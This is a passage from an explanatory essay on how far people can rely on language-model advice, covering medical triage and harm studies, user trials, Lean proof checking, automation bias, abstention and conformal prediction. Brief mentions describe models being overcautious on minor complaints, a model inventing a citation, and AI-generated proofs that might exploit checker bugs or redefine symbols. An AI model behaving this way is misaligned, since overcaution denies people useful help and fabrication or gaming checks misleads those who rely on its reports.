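The retest also allows a rough comparison between the six models and ChatGPT Health. On the descriptions without the added variations, the six models chose an acceptable level of urgency in 82% of their answers to the original prompt, and ChatGPT Health had done so in 80%. The six models did much better on the asthma attack with test results, where all 12 of their answers recommended the emergency department.

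*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a separate study, tested newer models on breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. If those 50 responses were independent, the confidence interval for ChatGPT-5.5's error rate would run from about 2% to 19%. ChatGPT-5.5 did far better than ChatGPT Health did on asthma, but the cases differ, so the improvement may not all be due to the model.

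*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* compared 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, with ten tries per case. Nearly all the models recognised both emergencies on every try. The exception was GPT-5, which missed them in 2 of 20 tries without reasoning and 3 of 20 with it. Asking again would probably have corrected these errors, since GPT-5 usually got the emergencies right. It would have helped less with minor complaints, where even the best model was right only 48% of the time. Too much caution about minor complaints therefore appears to be widespread among these models, and a tester can find it with very few cases.

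The mix of cases in a test can also raise or lower the score. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports that six models chose the right level of urgency 89% of the time. Half of the 50 cases were emergencies, which the models generally recognised. They more often confused routine appointments with care at home. Emergencies are presumably much rarer in ordinary use, so the same models could score lower there.

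### Harm from what the advice leaves out

Choosing among four levels of urgency is only a small part of medical advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined complete recommendations. Its cases come from written requests for advice about patients that family doctors and other generalists at Stanford sent to specialists. The researchers altered the details to protect patients' identities. The latest version, with tests from May and June 2026, has 100 cases in ten specialties, plus ten variants of each case that change details without changing the right advice.

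The researchers listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take in each case, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic, for a total of 4,249 across all cases. Three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9. A model commits an error of omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or higher, and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or lower. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors gave the action a severe rating. Language models then compared each answer with the list, and they agreed with doctors about as closely as the doctors agreed with each other.

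The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 language models and four specialised tools that look up medical sources before answering. The specialised tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the systems.

These rates describe what could happen if someone followed the answer as a complete plan. They are probably too high for a doctor who uses the answer as a list of suggestions. The grading was also strict, and the model often got no credit for an action that its answer implied but did not state. Many of the omissions concerned counselling or follow-up appointments, which a specialist might leave to the doctor who asked.

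Even so, omissions are a serious problem for anyone who relies on the advice, because an answer that is missing an important step can look complete. In the paracetamol example, a model might give the correct daily limit but never mention the cold remedy. A user who checked every sentence would find no errors.

*IatroBench* (2026), a test of six models with predictions registered in advance, also found that every model had a higher average score for harm by omission than for harm by commission. GPT-5.2 scored 1.13 for omission and 0.09 for commission, and Claude Opus scored 0.79 and 0.16. If developers try to make a model safer by having it say less, it will make fewer harmful recommendations but leave out more useful ones.

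Some errors in NOHARM depended on how the case was presented, since all the models did worse on the variants even though the right advice was the same. Other errors seem to be particular to one company's models. When one model reviewed another's answer, teams of models from different companies did better than teams from a single company, provided that the final reviewer was a strong model. This suggests that different companies' models made at least partly different errors.

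The sample is large enough to separate the best systems from the worst, but too small to show that severe errors are rare. A system with severe errors in 3 of 100 independent cases would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 8.5% for its severe error rate. The ten variants of each case don't narrow this range much, since they describe the same medical problem. The cases are also harder than most of what people ask a chatbot, because each had puzzled a doctor enough to consult a specialist.

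*No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites an evaluation in which doctors judged 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to patients' own questions unsafe. This is within NOHARM's range, although the two studies define failure differently.

### The same models in the hands of the public

Even a good answer can fail to help the person who reads it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them to imagine being in that situation at home. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use,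 which for most people meant a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses across ten scenarios.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using those same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They did no better than people without a model at choosing an action, and worse at naming a condition.

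Much of the information was lost when people wrote to the model and when they used its replies to reach a final answer. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message left out important details, and people added more in only seven of these. As a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of all conversations. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them right, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones.

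The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The cause may have been the randomness in how a model chooses its words or the small differences in what the participants wrote. Either way, neither person could have known that the other had received the opposite advice.

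Common substitutes for tests with real people did not predict these results well. The models' scores on medical examination questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients did better than the human participants, and the two groups' results were only weakly related. This is a reason for caution about tests like Nubank's, where models play the customers, at least when the subject is medicine.

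Because the study was randomised, it is good evidence that these three models did not help these participants with these ten problems. It is weaker evidence about other illnesses, and very weak evidence about current models, because all three date from 2024. OpenAI made a similar point about an earlier study, saying that it had used an older ChatGPT and that the company had since addressed some of the concerns, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026).

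Models have improved a great deal since then. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), doctors wrote answers to typical health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other doctors then compared these with answers from several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. They rated the answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI offers for free, above those written by doctors. They also found that it less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for information it needed, a weakness in the Oxford conversations.

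OpenAI also reports that the share of health answers in actual use with a possible factual error fell by 71% in two months. Without the starting rate, readers can't calculate how often possible errors still occur. A fall from 10% to 2.9% and a fall from 0.1% to 0.029% are both reductions of 71%.

These results measure the quality of the answers. The most relevant evidence on how people use a newer model's answers comes from NOHARM's randomised study of 101 American doctors. Each doctor wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any tools they liked. Unlike the public in the Oxford study, doctors did better with the model than without it. But they scored lower than leading models working alone, and they often left out good recommendations from GPT-5.4. If they had included all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than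 they did, and higher than the model's own plans.

The scoring may explain part of the doctors' disadvantage. A rubric that gives credit for every stated action favours long, thorough answers, and busy doctors may not write down what seems obvious. Still, the same gap between what a model offers and what people take from it appeared when experts used a much stronger model.

Good care also takes more than a good written answer. Sumant Ranji, a hospital doctor who worked on NOHARM, discusses the Oxford and Mount Sinai studies in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, and argues that human clinicians are still better at real-world triage. That is compatible with OpenAI's result, because a doctor in a clinic can do what a doctor replying to a chat message can't, which is examine the patient and notice what they haven't mentioned.

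### One distracting sentence

People can also give a model more information than it needs, and some of it may be misleading. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models that users can run on their own computers. The test had 200 multiple-choice questions about radiology, and a radiologist had marked which wrong options could lead to meaningful harm.

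| What the model received | Correct | High-risk errors |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% |
| Question and a clinician's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% |
| The same explanation with one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% |
| Results of a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% |

The distracting sentence lowered the models' accuracy by less than two percentage points, but it raised the number of high-risk errors by about a third. This was a mild test, because the clinicians had written the explanation knowing the right answer, and the rest of it still supported that answer. A patient who pastes in three contradictory web pages gives the model a harder problem.

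The two searches show why an accuracy score can mislead someone worried about harm. The multi-step search produced more right answers than the single search, but also more high-risk errors. Neither did nearly as well as the clinician's explanation, which no real user would have, since only someone who already knows the answer could write it.

Many of the dangerous errors were systematic. On each of the 15 worst questions, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models made a high-risk error when given only the question, so these 15 questions account for between a third and three-fifths of all high-risk errors in that condition. For eight models without extra information, taking a majority vote of repeated answers, usually 20, lowered the high-risk error rate only from 9.4% to 9.1%.

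The models were also nearly as consistent when they were dangerously wrong as when they were right. Their consistency averaged 95% for correct answers and 88% for high-risk errors, where 100% means that every repeated answer was the same. A user who repeated a question and kept getting the same answer would have learned little about whether that answer was safe.

These models are weaker than the best commercial ones, and the questions came from a single specialty. The finding that errors cluster in a few questions is still useful, because a hospital that can identify those questions can send them to a radiologist and let the model handle more of the others. A random sample of 50 of the 200 questions would include only three or four of the worst 15, so finding the worst questions takes a more deliberate search than measuring the average.

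### Legal questions

In the study of Colombian law mentioned earlier, the best model answered about nine in ten questions correctly, and the models often made the same mistakes. These were multiple-choice exam questions, and the medical studies give good reason not to treat such a score as a measure of advice. A tenant facing eviction has to decide which facts to mention, and may not know that the date on the letter matters. The most harmful error may also be an omission, as when a model explains the grounds for an appeal perfectly but doesn't mention that the deadline is on Friday.

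Examination questions that test a model's knowledge of the law therefore cannot show whether it can help the tenant. Researchers could find out by adapting the Oxford experiment. They would give people a tenant's letters and circumstances, let some consult a model and others use whatever they normally would, and have lawyers judge what each person decided to do. They could also give the same files to housing lawyers to see how often professionals miss the deadline.

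## Checking each answer instead of testing the model

A tenant who has a lawyer read the model's letter before sending it needs to know how many of the mistakes the lawyer would miss, not how often the model gets such letters wrong.

Suppose a model is wrong with probability *p*, and a check catches a share *s* of the wrong answers and passes all the right ones. Among the answers that pass, the share that are wrong is

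$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)}.$$

| Share of wrong answers caught | If the model is wrong 2% of the time | If the model is wrong 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 50% |
| Two-thirds | 0.7% | 25% |
| 99% | 0.02% | 1% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

If the check catches every wrong answer, the model's failure rate affects only how many tries it takes to get an answer that passes. With a weak check, the user still needs a good model and evidence that it is good.

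### A proof that a program can check

Mathematics comes closest to the bottom row of the table. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem has *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "*a* is true, or *b* is false, or *c* is true". The task is to find out whether any choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying all the choices takes about $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis was that nobody can do fundamentally better: for some fixed number $c > 0$, every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by two computer scientists, OpenAI's algorithm needs only about

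$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, apart from a much smaller factor. This exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so it eventually falls below *cn* for any *c*.

Anthropic released its own refutation, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Any of those tokens could have contained a mistake, but nobody had to estimate how often the model makes mistakes, because both refutations also exist as proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check.

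Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel, which confirms that each step follows from fixed rules. Other software can look for the steps by any method, however unreliable, because the kernel will reject any step that breaks the rules. Like the argument about the multiplier's columns, a proof covers every case of its statement.

A check like this can make a model useful even if it usually fails. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes an earlier release in which OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372, some of which covered only special cases. A 9% success rate would be far too low for medical advice, but in mathematics it produced perhaps the biggest single day in the subject's history. Of the 372 results, 42% came with complete Lean proofs. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs, and 14 others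 had needed repairs.

The manual for Lean puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to deceive, since such code might exploit a bug or change what a symbol means. It recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy first writes the statement to be proved. The tool then builds the submitted proof in isolation and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. It can also check the proof with several independently written kernels, all of which a false proof would have to pass.

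### Whether the statement says what was meant

None of this shows that the trusted person wrote the right statement. Suppose a model plans someone's paracetamol for the week, and a program checks that the plan never exceeds four grams per calendar day. A plan with four grams between 4 p.m. and midnight and another four between midnight and 8 a.m. will pass, although that is eight grams in sixteen hours. The program applied its rule correctly, but the rule should have limited the total in any 24 hours.

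Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) argues that the issue with the proof checker Lean is the risk of miscoded theorems rather than bugs. If someone codes a theorem incorrectly, Lean verifies a different one.

Stefan Szeider of TU Wien published a check of OpenAI's claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis the day after it was announced. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, he concluded that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker bound than the paper's. The exponent in the Lean version contains $(\log\log n)^2$ where the paper has $\log\log n$ (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). Either bound is enough to refute the hypothesis, but the Lean proof does not cover the paper's exact running time.

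Szeider also calculated that the version of the algorithm that achieves the paper's bound tries every choice of values, and so saves no work, unless the problem has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The theorem is true, but it would be a mistake to read "faster algorithm for 3-SAT" as advice about which software to buy.

Experts can help confirm that a formal statement means what it should. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who introduced the hypothesis in 1999, are among the theorists OpenAI chose to verify and study the proof. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler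 refutation a month later.

*ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) found such mismatches in an audit of ten projects from a campaign to find a faster way to multiply integers. Five carried the label "Proved", but three of these established the full claim and the other two proved it only for particular numbers.

The proof that Lean checks can also differ from the explanation that people read. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty written proof that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The written proof factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong because it equals −1 at $x=0$, where the original equals 1. When they asked the model to translate the argument into Lean, it produced a correct proof with the right factors. Lean accepted that proof, but the written argument was still wrong.

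Bastounis and colleagues found subtler differences between the paper and the Lean proof in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. They say that the Lean proof can't be used to confirm the paper's argument, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong. The difference between a correct answer and a correct explanation matters for advice too, because a patient who gets the right dose with a wrong explanation may apply that explanation to the next medicine.

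### Running code and looking up sources

Most advice has no formal statement to prove, but some answers include something a computer can run, such as a spreadsheet formula that calculates a dose from a patient's weight. Running the formula catches errors only at the weights someone tries, which is the same problem Dijkstra described. The tester also has to know the correct dose for each of those weights. A model can write the tests, but it may leave out the case it misunderstood when it wrote the formula.

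Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, found a way to detect errors without knowing the right outputs. They had each of 16 models write ten programs for the same task, then ran the programs on the same inputs. If two programs give different outputs where only one output is right, at least one program is wrong. If a program is wrong with probability *E* on a typical input, then

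$$P(\text{two programs disagree}) \le 2E,$$

because a disagreement requires the first to be wrong or the second to be wrong. Disagreement on 10% of inputs therefore implies an error rate of at least 5%.

On two standard collections of programming tasks, this method detected 69% and 66% of the tasks on which a model had written faulty programs, and it raised no false alarms. Using fifty programs instead of ten increased the detection rate by eight percentage points. The method misses a task if all the programs make the same mistake. It also has to compare outputs exactly, which is much harder with paragraphs of advice than with numbers.

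If an answer cites a source, the user can look it up. *The Price of Intelligence*, by Russinovich, Salem and colleagues, includes an invented citation as a demonstration. The citation is attached to a sentence about data security, and a note explains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet made it up. Anyone who searched for the cited paper would soon become suspicious. Software can do some of this checking by retrieving documents and comparing them with the model's claims.

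A real source may not support the claim, though, so the user has to read the relevant passage. Even a passage that supports the claim may be out of date or not apply to the user. Russinovich and colleagues warn that a model's answer to a legal question may rely on a law that a later one has replaced, or fail to account for differences between jurisdictions. Our tenant could find the section of a housing act exactly as the model quoted it and not know that it no longer applies.

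Checking an answer against its sources is worst at revealing omissions. In one example, a medical text recommends an antibiotic for bacterial meningitis, along with a steroid before or with the first dose to reduce complications. A model's summary gives the antibiotic and its dose correctly but leaves out the steroid. Every statement in the summary matches the source. This gap is serious because most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study were omissions. To find an omission, the user has to read the source for what the answer leaves out, which takes nearly as long as working without the model.

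### Asking a second model to review

A second model can check an answer for omissions as well as false statements, and running it costs very little. It will miss some errors because models make many of the same mistakes. Reviewers also differ greatly in how strict they are.

Mickus and Petkevičius cite a measurement of this from LeanTrail, a tool for comparing mathematical papers with Lean code. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged that the code expressed a claim from the paper, it was wrong 17.9% of the time because the code expressed something weaker. GPT-6 Sol never made this mistake, but it recognised only 52.4% of the claims that the code did express. If accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm, GPT-6 Sol is the better reviewer, although a person would then have to check almost half of the good answers as well as the bad ones.

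A reviewer's specific objections can be more useful than its verdict, because a person can check them. Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that they were concerned about one part of the Navier–Stokes proof and asked it to point out any discrepancies. In under three and a half minutes, it found the place where four derivatives had become five, and gave the page of the paper and the lines of code. They could confirm this by reading those lines. If the model had only replied that everything matched, they would have had much less to check.

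### Asking a professional to review

A pharmacist or lawyer may have information that no model was given, and can ask the user about it. But a professional who would have reached the right answer alone may accept a wrong one from a computer. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured this. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

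| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The system was simulated and produced ratings rather than text, so these figures don't measure how often a doctor would follow a language model's bad advice. The review suggests that fluent, confident prose might make the bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly.

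*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a larger experiment with similar results, in which 223 health professionals made simulated diagnoses. Correct AI advice helped them greatly, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. The review also reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Professional review may therefore be least effective on difficult questions, where the user needs it most.

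Doctors can also make too little use of good advice, as they did in the NOHARM trial. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial of 50 physicians. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The way the advice arrived may explain some of the contrast with the mammogram experiment. The radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, from a system that had just been right ten times in a row, whereas a doctor with a chatbot has to decide what to ask and what to do with the reply.

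A sensible precaution is for the professional to write down an answer before seeing the model's. A disagreement then prompts the professional to check which answer is wrong. This loses much of the time the model was supposed to save, so it makes most sense where a mistake would be serious.

### When the model declines to answer

The model can do some of the checking itself by declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong. This is called abstention. Whether to abstain depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs *c*, and no answer is worth 0. Answering is then worthwhile on average only if the probability *q* of being right satisfies

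$$q - c(1-q) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If a mistake is 99 times as bad, as it might be if it led to an overdose, the model should answer only when it is more than 99% likely to be right. A test that gives no marks for either a wrong answer or an abstention doesn't penalize mistakes, so a model will score best if it always guesses rather than abstaining.

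The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{all questions the model did not answer correctly}}.$$

In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

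It is easy to misread these figures as the share of answers that are wrong. Two invented models show the difference on a test of 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 5 | 5 | 50% | 5% |
| Model B | 40 | 12 | 48 | 20% | 23% |

Model B guesses less often on questions it can't answer correctly, but the answers it gives are more than four times as likely to be wrong, because there are far more of those questions. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs the figures in the last column.

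Instead of declining, a model can state how confident it is and leave the decision to the user. Its confidence is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Calibration alone doesn't make the number useful. A model that is right on 80% of questions and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell which fifth of the answers to doubt.

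Althoubi tried several measures of confidence taken from models' own output. When the smaller Qwen3 model assigned its answer a high probability, the answer was more likely to be right with reasoning off, but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on. Giving confident answers more weight in a vote did not reliably beat a simple majority in any of 280 combinations of method, model and test. A developer therefore has to check a confidence score against graded answers from the same model, with the same settings, before using it.

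### Setting the threshold from past answers

Conformal prediction, a statistical method that dates from the 1990s, uses graded answers to turn a confidence score into a guarantee. It works even if the score is badly calibrated. Here is a small example for a system that answers questions about doses:

1. Take 19 past questions, drawn at random from those people ask. Record the model's answer and confidence for each, and have a pharmacist grade the answers.
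2. List the confidence scores of the wrong answers, from highest to lowest. Suppose there are four: 97%, 88%, 71% and 55%.
3. Choose the share of questions on which the system may show a wrong answer, say 10%. With the new question there will be 20 in all, and 10% of 20 is two.
4. Set the threshold at the second-highest score on the list, 88%.
5. Show the answer to the new question only if its confidence is above 88%. Otherwise, send the question to the pharmacist.

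The system shows a wrong answer to the new question only if the answer's confidence is above 88%. That would make it one of the two most confident wrong answers among the 20 questions, counting the 19 old ones and the new one. If the new question comes from the same source as the old ones, it is no more likely than any other to be one of those two, so the chance that the system shows a wrong answer is at most 2 in 20, or 10%.

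In general, for *n* past questions and a tolerated rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the *k*th-highest score among the wrong answers, where *k* is $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down. If the scores are poor, the guarantee still holds, but the system will send more questions to the pharmacist. The lowest rate this method can guarantee without sending every question to the pharmacist is $1/(n+1)$, so a limit of one in 1,000 requires at least 999 graded answers.

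That is only a third of what the $3/n$ rule requires, because the guarantee is weaker. It holds only on average over the random choice of both the past questions and the new one. In the example, there is up to an 8% chance that the 19 questions produce a threshold at which the system shows wrong answers to more than 20% of users. The 10% is also a share of all questions, so if the system answers only half of them, up to a fifth of the answers it shows could be wrong.

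The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the old ones. A threshold set in August may be too low in January, when more people are taking cold remedies. A new version of the model can invalidate the guarantee immediately, because both its errors and its confidence scores may change.

The guarantee also does not cover each individual, because it applies to an average, as the $3/n$ bound does. If one question in twenty comes from someone with liver disease, the system could give all of these people a dangerous dose and still meet the 10% limit, as long as it shows a wrong answer to no more than 5% of everyone else. The developer could set a separate threshold for people with liver disease, but the system would have to know who they are, and each further group would need its own graded answers.

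### Advice that nobody can grade in time

Conformal prediction works only if somebody can grade the model's past answers. A pharmacist can check a paracetamol dose in a minute, but the results of some advice take decades to appear. If a model helps someone write a will with an ambiguous clause, the family may discover the ambiguity only after that person has died and can't explain what they meant. By then, the model might have been out of use for thirty years, and any record of which wills caused trouble would apply to that model.

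In other cases the result never appears. A tenant who accepts a settlement won't find out what a court would have awarded, and a patient who takes a drug to prevent a heart attack can't know whether they would have had one without it. A bad outcome doesn't show that the advice was bad, either. An operation that succeeds 95% of the time will fail for one patient in twenty, even if the advice to have it was good.

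Experts can still judge whether the advice was reasonable given what anyone knew at the time. This catches a missed deadline or a known drug interaction, but not a mistake that most experts share. A randomised trial can find such mistakes by comparing people who received the advice with people who didn't. But its result is an average over the group, so someone with a single piece of advice still has to decide whether to trust the model that wrote it.

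## How much evidence justifies relying on the advice

Acting on a model's answer is a bet, and whether it is a good one depends on what the person stands to gain and lose. Let *B* be the benefit of good advice and *H* the harm from a failure, and suppose for now that going without advice neither helps nor hurts. If the model fails with probability *p*, relying on it gains $(1-p)B - pH$ on average, which is better than nothing when

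$$p < \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

This is the rule for abstention seen from the user's side, with $H/B$ in place of *c*.

*H* is the average harm from a failure, which can be far below the harm from the worst one. Suppose that asking a model about paracetamol saves someone a ten-minute call to a pharmacist, and that a wrong dose could take 40 years off their life, which is about 2.1 million times as long. If every wrong dose were fatal, the model would have to fail less than once in 2.1 million answers, and showing this would take more than 6 million test cases without a failure. But most people who read a wrong dose will notice it, take it only once, or get treatment in time. If one wrong dose in 2,000 kills someone and the rest do no lasting harm, *H* is about 1,000 times *B* and the threshold is about 0.1%. By the $3/n$ rule, the model must then pass about 3,000 independent cases of that kind without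 a failure.

The figure of one in 2,000 is invented, and the real one would be hard to find. If the figure is wrong by a factor of ten, the number of test cases will be too, so the estimate of harm deserves as much care as the test.

Someone who cares only about the average outcome needs less evidence. With a flat prior, 1,000 test cases without a failure bring the expected failure rate below 0.1%. Another 2,000 clean cases guard against the possibility that a less reliable model passed by chance, which matters more to a hospital setting a policy for 100,000 patients than to one person with a headache.

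The failure rate in the formula also has to include mistakes people make when using the answers. If one reader in 100 misunderstands a correct dose and takes too much, the failure rate is at least about 1%, however good the model is.

### What the person would do otherwise

Going without advice is often dangerous. If it costs *D* on average, relying on the model is better when

$$p < \frac{B+D}{B+H}.$$

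The person may also be able to ask a professional, who makes mistakes too. Suppose the professional fails with probability *q*, the failures are as harmful as the model's, and a consultation costs *k* in money, time and trouble. Then the model is the better choice when

$$p < q + \frac{k}{B+H}.$$

Here are four invented cases, all with *H* at 1,000 times *B*. A consultation costs half of *B*.

| Problem | Alternative to the model | The model must fail less often than | Clean cases needed |
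|---|---|---|---|
| Mild headache | No advice, which does no harm | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| Mild headache | A pharmacist who is wrong 0.02% of the time | 0.07% | 4,300 |
| Worrying symptoms | No advice, with a 1% chance of harm *H* | 1.1% | 270 |
| Worrying symptoms | A doctor who is wrong 0.5% of the time | 0.55% | 540 |

People often cite doctors' mistakes to argue for a lower standard, and the last row shows how far that argument holds. A model that fails 0.5% of the time would be a poor source of advice about a headache but a slightly better choice than this doctor for the worrying symptoms. Still, access to a professional worth consulting always makes the standard stricter than it would be if the only alternative were no advice. A model that fails 2% of the time leaves the patient in the last row worse off than doing nothing, however many mistakes the doctor makes.

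The right row also depends on who is asking. A patient who can see a doctor this afternoon belongs in the last row, but one who would have to wait three weeks may be closer to the row above it.

### Doctors, drugs and aircraft

Some people reject this kind of arithmetic where lives are at stake, holding that no one should trust a life to a system that can't be fully tested, much as Parnas argued about missile defence. When the stakes are high enough, the formula leads to the same conclusion. If a failure does a million times as much harm as good advice does good, the model must get through 3 million graded cases without a failure, and grading them would take a pharmacist 28 years. No test that anyone is likely to run could then justify relying on the model alone. The formula also depends on values for *B* and *H*, and the people who supply them may have a commercial interest in the result.

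A general rule against relying on anything that hasn't been exhaustively tested would forbid too much, though. It would rule out doctors, drugs and aircraft, and going without them would also cause deaths. Whether this comparison supports relying on language models depends on why we trust doctors, drugs and aircraft.

The comparison with aircraft gives the least support for relying on a language model's advice. As Rabanser and colleagues note, the US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, a rate that no feasible amount of testing can confirm. To argue that an aircraft meets this target, engineers use other evidence, such as the known strength of the materials, backup systems and strict rules for writing the software, but nobody has comparable evidence for a language model.

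Drugs are a closer comparison. Chemists can't work out all of a drug's effects from its structure, so regulators rely heavily on trials, often with a few thousand patients. A trial that gives a drug to 3,000 people has a 55% chance of missing a side effect that affects one in 5,000. Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The drug had been approved in the United States five years earlier, and tens of millions of people had taken it by the time it was withdrawn.

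We accept that risk because trials for a stated use compare the health of people who took the drug with that of people who didn't, and because the molecule stays the same afterwards. Similar trials could justify relying on a language model for some uses. But most tests grade a model's answers rather than the health of the people who follow them, and the provider may replace the model before a trial ends.

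With doctors, the comparison runs into two objections: a model's mistakes can reach everyone at once, and doctors answer for theirs.

### One blind spot, 10,000 patients

Suppose 1,000 doctors each treat ten patients with the same rare illness, and each doctor has a 1% chance of not knowing about a dangerous drug interaction. About ten doctors will miss the interaction, and they will harm about 100 patients. Now suppose one model advises all 10,000 patients and has the same 1% chance of missing it. The average number of patients harmed is still 100, but there is a 99% chance that the model's advice harms nobody and a 1% chance that it harms all 10,000.

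The formula uses only averages, so it treats the two cases alike, but there are good reasons to treat them differently. A patient who doubts the advice of one of the ten doctors can ask another, who will almost certainly know about the interaction, whereas asking the same model again won't help. The ten doctors also have colleagues who may notice the mistake. And a disaster that harms 10,000 people at once can overwhelm hospitals.

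Extra copies of the same model don't provide an independent second opinion. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together.

Sharing one model has advantages too. A tester would need 3,000 cases per doctor, or 3 million in all, to show that each of the 1,000 doctors has a failure rate below 0.1%, and nobody examines doctors that thoroughly. Testing the model takes only 3,000 cases, because every patient gets the same model. When someone discovers the blind spot, the provider may be able to correct it for everyone within days, while some of the 1,000 doctors will not read a warning letter.

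Shared errors are therefore a reason to search hard for blind spots before release, to watch closely afterwards, and to let the number of users grow slowly. If 100 patients get the advice at first, instead of 10,000, a blind spot can harm at most 100 people before someone has a chance to notice it.

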